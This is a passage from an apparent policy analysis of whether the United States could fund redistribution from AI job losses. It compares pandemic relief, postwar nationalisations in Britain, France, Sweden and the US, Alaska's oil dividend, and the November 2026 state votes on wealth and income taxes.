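The best recent test of whether polarised parties can agree on large transfers began in March 2020. Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March and signed the Coronavirus Aid, Relief, and Economic Security (CARES) Act two weeks later. The act cost about $2.2 trillion, a tenth of annual US GDP. Republicans held the Senate and Democrats the House, yet no senator voted against it, and the House approved it by voice vote.

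Under the CARES Act of 2020, most adults in the United States received $1,200, plus $500 for each child. Unemployed people got an extra $600 a week until the end of July, and the law extended benefits to the self-employed, who normally did not qualify. Companies received loans that the government forgave if they kept paying their staff. Some of the money went to the well-off, because the law loosened limits on how much of their losses business owners could deduct.

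Congress could move quickly because the danger was plain and nobody could blame the people losing their jobs. Unemployment rose from 4.4% in March to 14.8% in April. State governments had ordered many businesses to close, so compensating their workers seemed fair even to conservatives who disliked welfare. Trump and many members of Congress also faced elections in November, and neither party wanted responsibility for a collapse. The government could borrow at very low interest rates, so the bill raised no major tax. Its most generous parts also had early expiry dates.

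The parties still disagreed about how generous to be. An amendment to stop unemployment benefits from exceeding a worker's previous wage failed in the Senate on a 48 to 48 vote, short of the 60 it needed. Lawmakers had wanted to replace each worker's lost wage, but they settled on a flat $600 because many states' computer systems were too outdated to calculate individual amounts. As a result, about two-thirds of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. Republicans cited this when they opposed extending the payment.

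The tax agency, by contrast, already had bank details or addresses for most households. This let it send about 160 million of the $1,200 payments between mid-April and early June, faster than a new agency could have.

A year later Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, though they needed the vice-president's vote to control a Senate split 50–50. They passed the American Rescue Plan in March 2021 by reconciliation, with no Republican support. It raised the child tax credit from $2,000 per child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six. It also gave the full amount to parents with little or no income, who had previously received less or nothing. From July to December the tax agency paid half of the credit in monthly instalments, which reached more than 60 million children.

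Child poverty fell from 9.7% in 2020 to 5.2% in 2021, on the Census Bureau measure that counts taxes and benefits. The bureau's researchers estimated that it would have been 8.1% without the larger child tax credit, so the credit explains about three points of the 4.5-point fall. In 2022, after the larger credit and other pandemic aid had ended, the rate was 12.4%.

Democrats had limited the increase to one year because a permanent one would have cost about $1.6 trillion over a decade. They expected parents to defend the payments once they started receiving them. But after only six months of monthly payments, Senator Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, refused to support the bill to renew them. He objected to the cost, to rising inflation and to paying parents who did not work. All fifty Republican senators opposed the bill, so it could not pass without his vote.

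By then the emergency that had united the parties was fading. Unemployment had fallen below 4% and prices were rising at 7% a year. Renewing the larger child credit would also have required taxes or more borrowing in a normal economy, and it reopened the old argument about whether aid should require work. Most important, opponents did not have to pass anything, because the larger credit would stop unless it was renewed, whereas Social Security payments continued by default.

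In January 2024 the House voted 357 to 70 for a smaller increase in the child tax credit, aimed at poorer families, but the bill won only 48 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Republicans raised the maximum credit to $2,200 in 2025 through reconciliation, without restoring the full amount for the poorest parents.

The pandemic also led to calls to tax people who had grown richer during it, but these had little success in Washington. Alvarado and her colleagues suggest that leading politicians did not take up the compensation argument. That may be part of the reason, but cheap borrowing is a simpler explanation, since it let Congress pay for the aid without raising taxes.

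### How AI job losses compare

The sudden shock of the pandemic clearly helped large transfers pass in 2020, but the Depression shows that a slow shock can also change the law if it becomes severe enough. Congress passed the Social Security Act nearly six years after the stock market crash, when about one worker in five was still unemployed. If AI mostly reduces hiring, it may be many years before unemployment rises as fast as it did in the pandemic or as high as it did in the Depression.

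Blame could be a greater obstacle. In 2020 a virus had caused the job losses and governments had ordered the closures, so supporters of aid to the unemployed did not have to win an argument about capitalism. Companies, economists and politicians will probably disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated. Voters who do blame AI companies may be more willing to tax them, but a tax would also give the companies a reason to fight the bill, whereas no industry had much reason to fight the CARES Act.

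Paying people would be relatively easy, because the tax agency could send everyone money within weeks and unemployment offices could raise existing benefits. But the government would have to create a new national fund to hold AI shares.

Unified government was decisive in 1935 and 2021 but unnecessary in 2020, when both parties wanted to spend and neither had to raise taxes. So under the divided government that begins in January 2027, temporary aid funded by borrowing has a much better chance than a permanent transfer funded by taxing the rich. A stock market crash caused by AI companies might provide the sudden shock that gradual job losses do not, but it would also destroy some of the wealth that supporters of redistribution hope to tax. If the government rescued the companies, it might end up owning part of them for reasons unrelated to redistribution.

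## How democracies have nationalised companies, and what became of it

Democracies have mostly taken over companies that were failing or that they needed in a war. Britain after 1945 and France after 1981 are exceptions, where governments won elections on a promise to nationalise industries and kept it. Both countries paid the owners, and later governments sold most of the companies. In the 1970s, Swedish unions proposed something much closer to the stock transfer in Verasight's poll. Parliament passed a weak version, and a new government scrapped it eight years later.

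### Britain: bonds for shares

Britain's Labour Party won 393 of the 640 seats in the House of Commons in July 1945, with just under half the vote. Its manifesto had named the main industries it meant to nationalise, and the new government took over all of them in less than six years. By 1950 public corporations employed about 2.4 million people, slightly over a tenth of the working population, according to *Nationalized Industries and Services*.

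The Bank of England's price below comes from Hansard (1949), the official record of Parliament, and the others from Hansard (1970).

| Industry | State takes over | Government bonds issued to the owners | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 1946 | £58 million | Still public |
| Coal | 1947 | £242 million | Sold in 1994 |
| Railways and other transport | 1948 | £1,074 million (up to 1962) | Much of road haulage sold in the 1950s; railways sold in the 1990s, with train operators returning to public ownership since 2025 |
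| Electricity | 1948 | £341 million | Mostly sold in 1990 and 1991 |
| Gas | 1949 | £189 million | Sold in 1986 |

Shareholders in the Bank of England had been earning £12 a year on each £100 of stock. In exchange for each £100, they got £400 of government bonds paying 3%, which also came to £12 a year. Time described this as government stock "at same yield". Because the state paid in bonds, the chancellor, Hugh Dalton, told the Commons that "no new money will necessarily be required" (Hansard, 1945). The Bank and the new National Coal Board then had to cover the interest on their own bonds.

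On these terms, nationalisation changed who ran the mines but left their former owners about as rich as before. Inflation redistributed more, because the bonds paid fixed interest and prices more than doubled by 1970. Miners also gained more say through their union, and far fewer died underground, according to Gibbs, McCartney and Phillips in *The Fundamentals of Public Ownership*. But most managers came from the old industry, which disappointed people who had hoped for workers' control.

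Steel was more contentious because the companies were growing and profitable. The House of Lords, which had a large Conservative majority, could delay a bill for two years, so Labour passed a law cutting that to one. It also agreed to wait until after the next election, which it won in February 1950 with a majority of only five seats. The state acquired 94 steel companies a year later, and Labour lost power eight months after that.

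By November 1954 the Conservatives had sold companies that did about half of the nationalised steel business (Hansard, 1954). An MP said that the state had paid about £21 million for United Steel, the largest producer, and sold it for about £23 million (Hansard, 1953). Labour nationalised most of the industry again in 1967, and Margaret Thatcher's government sold it in 1988. In April 2025 Parliament passed an emergency law in a single day to give ministers more control of the Scunthorpe steelworks. The Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?* describes this as short of full nationalisation.

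Steel was easy to sell partly because it was profitable, whereas few investors in the 1950s wanted worn-out mines and railways. But profitability can't be the whole explanation. Gibbs and colleagues note that electricity was also growing and profitable, yet the Conservatives kept it nationalised for almost forty years. The form of ownership probably mattered too. Labour merged hundreds of electricity suppliers, many already owned by local councils, into one system. It nationalised steel by buying the shares and leaving each company intact under its own board, so a later government could sell the shares again. A public fund holding stock in several AI companies would be just as easy to break up.

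The steel owners also disputed the price. Socialist Standard's *Nationalisation of Iron and Steel*, a hostile editorial from 1948, recounts newspaper complaints that the government would pay £300 million for assets worth at least £600 million. The minister answered that he was paying stock exchange prices. With AI companies, the owners would probably argue for the market price and the government for the value of the assets, because investors value the companies at far more than their buildings and chips cost.

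Labour was the last British party to campaign on a programme of this kind, in 2019. It proposed to nationalise mail, water, energy networks, train operators and broadband. *Labour's nationalisation policy*, from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, estimated that this would cover at least 5% of the assets of all private companies in the country. Labour lost heavily, though Brexit dominated the election.

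### France: a higher price and a quick retreat

François Mitterrand won the French presidency in May 1981, and in June his Socialists won an outright majority in the National Assembly. On 18 December the Assembly passed a law nationalising five industrial groups, 36 banks and two finance companies (Assemblée nationale, 1982). The Senate, where the right had a majority, had voted by 184 to 109 that the bill was unconstitutional (Sénat, 1982), but the Assembly can overrule the Senate. Opposition members of both chambers then referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a law before it takes effect.

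On 16 January 1982, France's Constitutional Council accepted nationalisation in principle and upheld 44 of the law's 51 articles. But it held that the Declaration of the Rights of Man of 1789 requires "just and prior" compensation when the state takes property, and that the government's formula fell short (Conseil constitutionnel, 1982). The formula relied partly on share prices from 1978 to 1980, with no allowance for inflation since then. The government wrote a more generous one, which raised the cost by roughly a quarter. It then used a procedure that counts a bill as passed unless the Assembly votes the government out (Sénat, *Projet de loi de nationalisation*, 1982). The new law took effect in February, nine months after Mitterrand's election and about a month later than it would have without the ruling.

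Share prices plunged after the election, and the government tightened controls on taking money out of the country. Before the state could take over the bank Paribas, some of its managers helped transfer control of its Swiss subsidiary to a friendly foreign holding company, so the state got the bank without one of its most valuable parts.

In his first year Mitterrand also raised the minimum wage, pensions and family benefits while France's trading partners were in recession. French people spent much of the extra money on imports, the trade deficit grew, and the government devalued the franc three times in eighteen months. In March 1983 it turned to spending cuts and higher taxes. The spending programme explains the currency crisis better than nationalisation does, although critics often cite the episode as proof that investors will punish nationalisation. The former owners had received bonds,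 and the government was stimulating demand when nobody else was. Nationalisation did add to the strain, because several of the industrial groups were losing money and needed new capital from the state.

The right won the parliamentary election of 1986 and began selling the companies that year. Sales stopped after the stock market crash of 1987 and resumed in 1993. By the end of the decade, the state had sold nearly all of them.

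### Sweden's plan to take shares out of profits

Rudolf Meidner, an economist at LO, Sweden's largest union confederation, designed a way for workers to take over companies without buying them. LO had long negotiated similar pay rises across the economy, so workers at the most profitable companies accepted less than they could have won. Meidner wanted to compensate them for the extra profit that went to shareholders as a result. His case was more specific than Sanders's argument about collective intelligence, because these workers had given up wages under agreements their own unions had signed.

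Meidner and his colleague Anna Hedborg published the plan in 1975, and LO adopted it in 1976. Each year, every company with more than 50 or 100 employees would issue new shares worth 20% of its pre-tax profit to funds run by the unions. The money would stay in the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own a shrinking part of the company.

Suppose a company has assets worth 1,000 and has issued 1,000 shares, each representing assets worth 1. It makes a profit of 10%, or 100. It keeps 20 of the profit, pays the other 80 to shareholders and issues 20 new shares to the fund. The fund now holds 20 of 1,020 shares, or just under 2%. If profits stay at 10% of assets, the number of shares grows by 2% a year and doubles to 2,000 in 35 years, at which point the fund owns half. At a profit of 20%, the number of shares grows by 4% a year and doubles in about 18 years.

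Ikebe (2022), in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, reproduces the plan's own table, which gives slightly longer times.

| Yearly profit | Fund's share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 35 years | Years to reach about half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 18% | 29% | 75 |
| 10% | 17% | 32% | 49% | 35 |
| 15% | 24% | 43% | 62% | 25 |
| 20% | 30% | 52% | 72% | 20 |

These results depend on how the law values a share. Meidner and Hedborg based the value on a company's assets, because large shareholders could easily have manipulated prices on Sweden's small stock market. For an AI company, the choice would largely determine how quickly the fund gained ownership. Such a company might have assets of 100, a profit of 20 and a market value of 1,000. If the law values shares by assets, new shares worth 4 expand the total by 4% a year, and the fund owns half the company in about 18 years.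 If it values them by market price, the total expands by 0.4% a year, and the fund needs about 174 years. A company that spends all its revenue on computing power and research would report no profit and so issue no shares to the fund, whatever its market value.

The Social Democrats, LO's political allies, lost power in September 1976 after four decades in government. In 1978 a joint proposal by the party and LO limited the compulsory share transfer to companies with more than 500 employees, but the party's leaders thought even that went too far. By 1981 Kjell-Olof Feldt, soon to be finance minister, had replaced the transfer with a plan for the funds to tax companies and use the money to buy shares on the market.

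Business groups still treated the funds as a threat to private ownership. They campaigned against them using the labour movement's own methods, including mass rallies (Westerberg, 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*). Between September 1981 and August 1982, opposition to the funds rose from 38% to 57% and support fell from 27% to 15%. The Social Democrats won the September 1982 election anyway, since voters cared more about jobs and the economy. In October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. Parliament passed the law that December.

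The law created five regional funds, financed until 1990 by a small payroll charge and a 20% tax on profits above a threshold. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company. At the end of 1991 the funds held 2.6% of the value of the Stockholm stock exchange. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that they had generally met their financial goals but gave workers little influence over companies. Westerberg, using more of the official records, found that the funds did slightly worse than the market. When one fund wanted a board seat at the clothing company H&M, the majority owner refused.

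A centre-right government took power in 1991, and its first bill abolished the funds. It gave the money to research foundations and new venture capital companies, partly so that a future Social Democratic government could not bring the funds back. One of these companies, Bure, later invested heavily in private hospitals and schools.

Scholars disagree about who defeated the original plan. Westerberg says the business campaign turned the public against the funds and pushed the party to keep softening its proposals. Ikebe blames the Social Democratic leaders, who disliked the plan from the beginning, and points out that most of the campaign came after they had removed the compulsory share transfer. In *Wage-Earner Funds in Sweden*, del Rosal (2025) blames both. The dates support Ikebe's account of the party's early retreat. But party leaders could predict how investors would react, especially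 when Swedish industry was in crisis, so the dates can't rule out the kind of business influence Lindblom described.

The Swedish polls are a warning to Americans who support taking half of AI companies' stock. Sweden had one of the strongest labour movements in the world, yet support for the plan collapsed within a year, even though it had already lost its most radical part. Meidner chose not to pay individual workers, because he wanted the funds to keep their shares and spend the dividends on education and research. As a result, nobody lost a regular payment when the government closed the funds.

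### War, seizure and rescue in the United States

The United States has never permanently nationalised a large, healthy industry. In December 1917, with the country at war and freight trains backed up across the east, President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways under a power Congress had given him the year before. Congress then guaranteed the owners a yearly payment equal to their average operating income over the three years to mid-1917. Wages rose, and the rail unions proposed that the government buy the railways and share control with workers and managers. Congress instead returned them to their owners in March 1920, after the government had lost more than $1 billion. Higgs's ratchet did not keep the railways in government hands, although regulation of them grew stricter.

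President Harry Truman tried something similar in 1952, during the Korean War, but without a law authorising it. Hours before a national steel strike, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The steel companies sued and won six to three in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that Truman had made law, which only Congress can do. In a separate opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this kind of power in 1947.

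To seize an AI company, even in an emergency, a president would therefore need a law that allowed it. The ruling does not stop a president from buying shares from a company that agrees to sell, as the Trump administration did with the chipmaker Intel in 2025.

The largest American stakes came from the financial crisis of 2008. That September the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy and guarantee home loans, under a law that Congress had passed in July with votes from both parties. The Treasury got the right to buy almost 80% of each company's ordinary shares for next to nothing. Days later the Federal Reserve lent up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG) in return for a nearly 80% stake.

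The next case, General Motors, shows how a president can get around a blocking minority in the Senate by using money Congress has already approved. In December 2008 the House passed a bill to lend money to carmakers, but only 52 senators voted to end debate, eight too few. President George W. Bush then lent General Motors money from a fund Congress had created to rescue banks. In 2009, under President Barack Obama, the company went through bankruptcy. The Treasury had put in about $50 billion and received 61% of the new company, while the old shareholders lost nearly everything.

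Neither Bush nor Obama wanted the government to own these companies. The Treasury sold its last shares in AIG in 2012, at an overall profit of about $23 billion, and its last shares in General Motors in 2013, at a loss of more than $10 billion. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, however, were still under government control in 2025, largely because Congress never agreed on what should replace them. They had returned to profit and paid the Treasury about $300 billion, compared with the $191 billion they had received. The profits went into the general budget, where few taxpayers would have noticed them. Gridlock usually protects owners from nationalisation, but it can also prolong state control that has no deadline.

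### What Alaska's dividend did to its budget

Alaska's government already owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, where companies found North America's largest oil field in 1968, so it did not have to take anything from an owner. In 1976 voters approved, by about two to one, a constitutional amendment that puts at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings, but spending the principal would take another amendment. Since 1982 almost every resident, including children, has received an equal dividend each year, starting at $1,000.

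Alaskans soon came to see the dividend as theirs. In 1999 the governor and legislature asked voters whether the state could spend part of the fund's earnings on public services, and more than 80% said no. The state had also abolished its income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful. So when the price of oil collapsed in 2014, Alaska had a large deficit, no state income or sales tax, and a yearly payment that most voters wanted to keep.

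Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016, to $1,022, and Alaska's Supreme Court upheld the cut because the constitution protected the fund but not the dividend. Walker dropped out of his re-election race in 2018 with little chance of winning. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, had promised a dividend of about $3,000, and in 2019 he tried to cut the state's contribution to its university by about 40% to help balance the budget. After protests and a campaign to remove him from office, he restored most of the university's money, and the legislature paid a dividend of $1,606. By 2025 the dividend was back to $1,000, which after inflation was worth less than a third of the first dividend.

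Policy feedback kept the dividend alive through four decades of mostly Republican government, but it did not protect the dividend's size. Supporters of a national AI fund rarely mention that the dividend competes with schools and universities for the state fund's earnings, which now supply more than half of the state's general budget in most years. Bringing back an income tax is hard when voters can reply that the state should stop sending out cheques first. But because every resident gets the same amount, cutting the dividend takes a far larger share of a poor family's income than an income tax would.

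A national version of Alaska's fund would need $5.3 trillion to pay $1,000 a year to each of 265 million American adults, if it spent 5% of its value each year, as Alaska's roughly does. For half of the AI companies' stock to be worth that much, the companies would need a combined value of more than $10 trillion.

### Why AI companies would be harder to take over

Governments in these cases mostly took over companies because private owners could not do something the state needed done. They seldom took over a profitable industry to carry out a party's programme. British electricity and steel are the clearest exceptions, and the next government began to privatise the steel industry.

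| Takeover | Main trigger | Condition of the companies | How long the state held on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anglo-Persian Oil, 1914 | Naval security | Young and short of capital | More than 60 years |
| US railways, 1917 | War | Congested and short of money | About two years |
| British coal, 1947 | Party programme | Run down | 47 years |
| British steel, 1951 | Party programme | Profitable | Most sold within a decade or so |
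| French banks and industry, 1982 | Party programme | Mixed, with several losing money | From about 5 to 17 years |
| AIG, 2008 | Rescue | Close to collapse | 4 years |
| General Motors, 2009 | Rescue | Bankrupt | 4 years |

Parties that oppose nationalisation also use it to rescue failing companies. Gibbs and colleagues note that a Conservative government reluctantly nationalised the engine maker Rolls-Royce in 1971. When a company is about to fail, hardly anyone fights a takeover, because its owners have little to lose and its workers want the state to step in. The owners of a profitable AI company would fight a takeover in Congress and in the courts. If they lost, the state would have to pay them the market price, unless judges accepted that a compulsory issue of shares was a tax rather than a taking of property. At the full market price, nationalisation would redistribute wealth only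 if the companies later grew faster than investors had expected.

AI companies could also lose much of their value during a takeover. A coal company's main asset is in the ground, but a company like OpenAI depends heavily on a few thousand people who could work elsewhere. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Employees would have at least as strong a reason to leave if the government took half their shares.

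Moving abroad would be harder than changing jobs. Most of the leading companies' data centres and many of their customers are in the United States, and the American government controls exports of the most advanced chips. It therefore has more power over AI companies than the French government had over a Swiss subsidiary, provided it acts against all of them at once and doesn't let staff move to a competitor.

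Anglo-Persian Oil, later BP, may be the most useful precedent for a government taking a stake in a growing company. In 1914 the Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil and wanted a secure supply. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, persuaded Parliament to buy just over half of the company for about £2 million. The company got capital it badly needed and a long contract to supply the navy, so its owners welcomed the state's investment. AI companies also need huge amounts of capital, and both American parties regard AI as vital to national security. A stake acquired for national security could win Republican votes that a plan to share wealth would not. But Churchill's aim was to secure fuel for warships, and the dividends went to the Treasury.

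## The elections and ballot measures that tested the demand

In November 2026, majorities in California, Washington and Colorado voted to keep or raise taxes on high incomes. But Californians also rejected a tax on billionaires' wealth and voted to ban such taxes in future. These votes are better evidence than poll answers because money depended on the result and both sides had campaigned for months. The measures had nothing to do with AI job losses, although many of the Californians who would have paid the wealth tax made their fortunes in technology.

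### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax on California's billionaires of 5% of their net worth. A health workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, collected the signatures to put it on the ballot. According to the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the tax would have covered shares, businesses, art and intellectual property, but not real estate or most retirement savings. Nine-tenths of the money would have gone to health care and the rest mainly to education and food assistance.

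The rate applied to the whole fortune, as the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* explains, so the drafters phased it in so that crossing $1 billion wouldn't trigger a sudden large bill. Under the formula in the California Budget & Policy Center's *Billionaire Tax Explained*, someone worth $1.05 billion would have owed 2.5%, or about $26 million, rising to the full 5%, or $55 million, for someone worth $1.1 billion. Mark Zuckerberg, with about $200 billion, would have owed around $10 billion.

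The union's case resembled the compensation argument for wartime taxes. The Republican budget law of 2025 had cut federal health spending and taxes on the rich, so the union could argue that the government had favoured billionaires at patients' expense. The measure had 47.2% of the vote, with 52.8% against, when the Associated Press called the result on 9 November.

Proposition 42, which billionaires paid to put on the same ballot, bans new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property, and restricts retroactive taxes. It led with 54% in early counts, but by 13 November its lead had shrunk to 2.6 points (Kiernan, 2026, *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes*). Legislators cannot override the measure. The union has talked of trying again in 2028, but it would have to persuade voters to lift the ban as well as pass the tax.

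The same voters approved Proposition 3, which makes permanent the higher tax rates on incomes above about $371,000 for a single person. These rates were due to expire in 2031. They affect about the top 2% of taxpayers and raise between $5 billion and $15 billion a year (Marsden, 2026, *5 states vote for major changes to income tax*). At that pace, they will take between 7 and 20 years to raise as much as the union expected from the billionaire tax. Californians were therefore willing to take very large sums from rich people, but not in the form the union proposed.

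Proposition 40 was popular early in the year, but by autumn, polls showed more opponents than supporters, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press's *California Rejects Billionaire Wealth Tax in Major Election Showdown* (2026). Support for Sweden's wage-earner funds similarly fell once business groups campaigned against them. Most Californian initiatives also fail. Of the 410 that have qualified for the ballot since 1911, voters had passed only 141 before this election.

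### What the billionaires spent

Reports of the spending differ because they count different things. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*, totals billionaires' spending against Proposition 40. *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (ABC News, 2026) reports the $333 million that a single committee raised to oppose Proposition 40 and support Proposition 42. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, say that billionaires gave $159 million to the campaign for Proposition 42. Adding these sums would probably count some of the money twice. Opponents of the tax outspent its supporters by more than ten to one, so supporters spent less than $38 million.

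Opponents spent $378 million, which was enormous for a ballot campaign but tiny compared with the tax. If the tax would have raised $100 billion, the spending had to lower its chance of passing by only 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile for billionaires as a group. If it would have raised $40 billion, the spending had to lower that chance by about one point. In the voter guide, supporters said that Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, had already given over $57 million and was worth nearly $300 billion. If he had owed the tax on all of his wealth, his bill would have been close to $15 billion.

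Those who would have gained had much less reason to donate. The $100 billion comes to about $2,600 for each of 39 million Californians, mostly as health services that many might never use.

The billionaires' rival measures also depleted the union's funds. Kiernan reports that the union had to spend most of its available money on gathering signatures, so it could do little to answer the advertisements that followed. Those advertisements presented the tax as a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts. The campaign for Proposition 42 used the same fear. In its official argument in the California Secretary of State's *Prohibits New State Personal Property Taxes and Certain Retroactive State Taxes*, the campaign promises to protect pensions and savings and never mentions billionaires.

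This is a problem for the idea, suggested by Kuziemko and colleagues' estate tax experiment, that a wealth tax becomes popular once people learn that nearly everyone is exempt. Every California household could read in the state's voter guide that only billionaires would pay, but the guide also included the opponents' claim that legislators could later extend the tax to everyone's savings.

### The split among Democrats and the failed 2% offer

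Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed Proposition 40 from early on, tried to negotiate it off the ballot and later endorsed Proposition 42. He argued that a one-time tax would not solve the state's lasting budget problems. Both parties' candidates for governor also opposed Proposition 40, as did the teachers' union, the state's Planned Parenthood organisation, the firefighters and the building trades. Supporters included Bernie Sanders, Representative Ro Khanna and the nurses' union.

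Some of this opposition was about who would get the money. California's constitution reserves a share of ordinary state revenue for schools, but Proposition 40 exempted its own revenue from that rule. Opponents said this would cost schools $3 billion a year. Proposition 3 gives schools and community colleges about 40% of what it raises. The teachers' union might have supported a tax on the same fortunes if more of the money had gone to schools.

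In June, shortly before the measure qualified for the ballot, the union offered to cut the rate from 5% to 2%, which would still have raised up to about $40 billion. Newsom's office replied that the tax remained fundamentally flawed, and the talks failed. He then backed a ban on wealth taxes, whatever their rate, so the rate was evidently not his only objection.

The two results together suggest that few voters objected only to how Proposition 40 was written. Someone who disliked this tax but wanted a better one should have voted against both Proposition 40 and the ban in Proposition 42. If there had been many such people, Proposition 42 would have lost easily, but just under 49% voted against it, barely more than the 47% or 48% who voted for the tax. This evidence is not conclusive, because some people may have supported Proposition 42 to protect their pensions without realising that it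 would also block a better-written tax on billionaires.

### Whether the rich would have left

Opponents warned that billionaires would move away and stop paying California's income tax. The drafters had tried to prevent this by taxing any billionaire who lived in the state on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote. Moving after that date would not have avoided the tax unless a court struck down the residency rule, which was a real risk.

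Billionaires could still have left for fear of another wealth tax, and the state would then have lost their future income tax payments. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst estimated that all such responses would probably cost less than $1 billion a year, compared with tens of billions raised by the wealth tax itself. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, expected the tax to raise only about $40 billion at first because they thought more people had left or would leave. Losses of $1 billion a year would take 40 years to cancel out even that smaller amount.

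The campaign against the tax, citing Stanford economists, instead told voters that California would lose $25 billion. That figure depends on the state losing much more income tax than the Legislative Analyst expected. Nobody can be sure who was right, because no American state has tried a tax like this. But billionaires pay little income tax relative to their wealth, which makes the Legislative Analyst's lower estimate more plausible.

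A national tax would raise less fear that rich people will leave. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and a rich person who gives up citizenship may have to pay tax on gains on their assets, including shares they haven't sold.

### Three income taxes that won

| Vote in November 2026 | Tax in question | If nothing had changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 40 | 5% of billionaires' wealth, once | No such tax | Voters rejected the tax, with about 53% against |
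| California, Proposition 3 | Higher rates on incomes above about $371,000 | Rates expire in 2031 | Voters kept the rates |
| Washington, Initiative 645 | 9.9% on income above $1 million | Tax begins in 2028 | Voters kept the tax, by about 58% in the election-night count |
| Colorado, Amendment 87 | Rates of up to 8.4%, replacing a flat tax | Flat rate of 4.4% | Voters adopted the tax, with 51.4% in favour |

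Washington's result broke with a long history of voters rejecting such taxes. They approved an income tax in 1932, but the state's supreme court struck it down, and they had since rejected income and corporate taxes ten times. Democrats in the legislature passed the 9.9% tax in March 2026 without a public vote, and its opponents then forced a vote on repeal. According to OPB's *Washington voters likely to keep 'millionaires tax' after election night returns* (2026), the labour-backed campaign to keep the tax raised more than three times as much as the campaign to repeal it. The courts could still strike down the tax, since the old ruling against income taxes remains the precedent.

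Washington's tax will fund benefits that many people will notice. Young-Flynn (2026), in *WA initiatives saw mixed results, while progress prevailed nationwide*, lists free school meals, a cash credit for over 460,000 more people and lower sales taxes on some necessities. Her organisation campaigned for the tax, so the list is selective, but it shows what supporters could promise. If the payments begin before opponents can force another vote, policy feedback may make the tax harder to repeal.

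Colorado's measure cuts taxes for nearly everyone with a taxable income below about $511,000 and raises them for people above that, bringing in nearly $2 billion more a year overall. Voters passed it even though the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, and his newly elected Democratic successor, Phil Weiser, opposed it (Alvarez 2026, *Colorado's blue wave delivers historic income tax overhaul*).

Voters elsewhere made it harder to tax the rich. North Carolina lowered its constitutional limit on income tax rates from 7% to 3.5%, and Iowa now requires a two-thirds vote in both legislative chambers to raise income tax rates. These measures and California's Proposition 42 may matter more in the long run than any single tax vote, because each lets a minority or an earlier majority block a later majority. If AI later creates strong demand for redistribution, state legislators will have fewer ways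 to respond.

### Why the wealth tax lost

The three income taxes won and the wealth tax lost, which suggests that voters accept a higher tax on what rich people earn but not on what they own. California is the best comparison because the same people voted on both kinds of tax on the same day. Income tax is familiar, while a tax on assets can sound like a threat to anyone with a pension account. But Proposition 3 also had the advantage of keeping rates that Californians had already paid for more than a decade. One vote on a wealth tax is not enough to separate voters' dislike of the idea from the effects of the campaign against it.

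The better-funded side won in both California's wealth tax contest and Washington. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at defeating ballot measures than at passing their own. Opponents only have to create doubt, since unsure voters can vote no and leave the law as it is. The billionaires were a partial exception because they narrowly passed Proposition 42, but their other rival measure, Proposition 41, failed.

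Colorado is the main evidence against blaming the defeat on divided Democratic leaders, because Amendment 87 passed there despite opposition from a popular party's leaders. But their opposition was milder than Newsom's. Polis objected to higher rates on businesses but said he was "fine with" the changes to individual taxes, according to Focal News' *Amendment 87 Backers Declare Victory* (2026). Weiser promised to carry out the measure if it passed. Newsom endorsed a permanent ban on the kind of tax his opponents wanted. Trusted opponents also made the billionaires' money more effective, because an advertisement quoting a teacher or a doctor is more persuasive than one quoting a founder of Google.

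Voters' preference for existing law may explain as much as any of these. In three of the four contests, the result kept an existing tax rule in place. The exception was Colorado, where the change gave most taxpayers a small tax cut.

The type of tax is also closely connected to the money spent against it. Under Washington's law, someone earning $2 million will owe $99,000 a year, so hardly any taxpayer has reason to spend tens of millions on a campaign. A wealth tax on about 200 people, with many tax bills in the hundreds of millions or billions, gives each of them a strong reason to do so. A law taking half of the AI companies' shares would produce even stronger opposition. The owners of a single company worth $1 trillion would lose $500 billion, five times the highest estimate for Proposition 40.

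It was also a very good year for the left. Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, told the Associated Press that he did not expect such a favourable electorate again soon. The wealth tax lost in a heavily Democratic state during a Democratic wave, so a similar tax would probably do worse in most of the country. However, a campaign with a larger budget and the governor's support might have gained the three points it needed.

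### Why the AI industry's money did less in the midterms

AI companies and their investors also spent heavily in 2026, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but cannot coordinate with candidates. The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and is backed by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards, and its donors include Anthropic's chief executive. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

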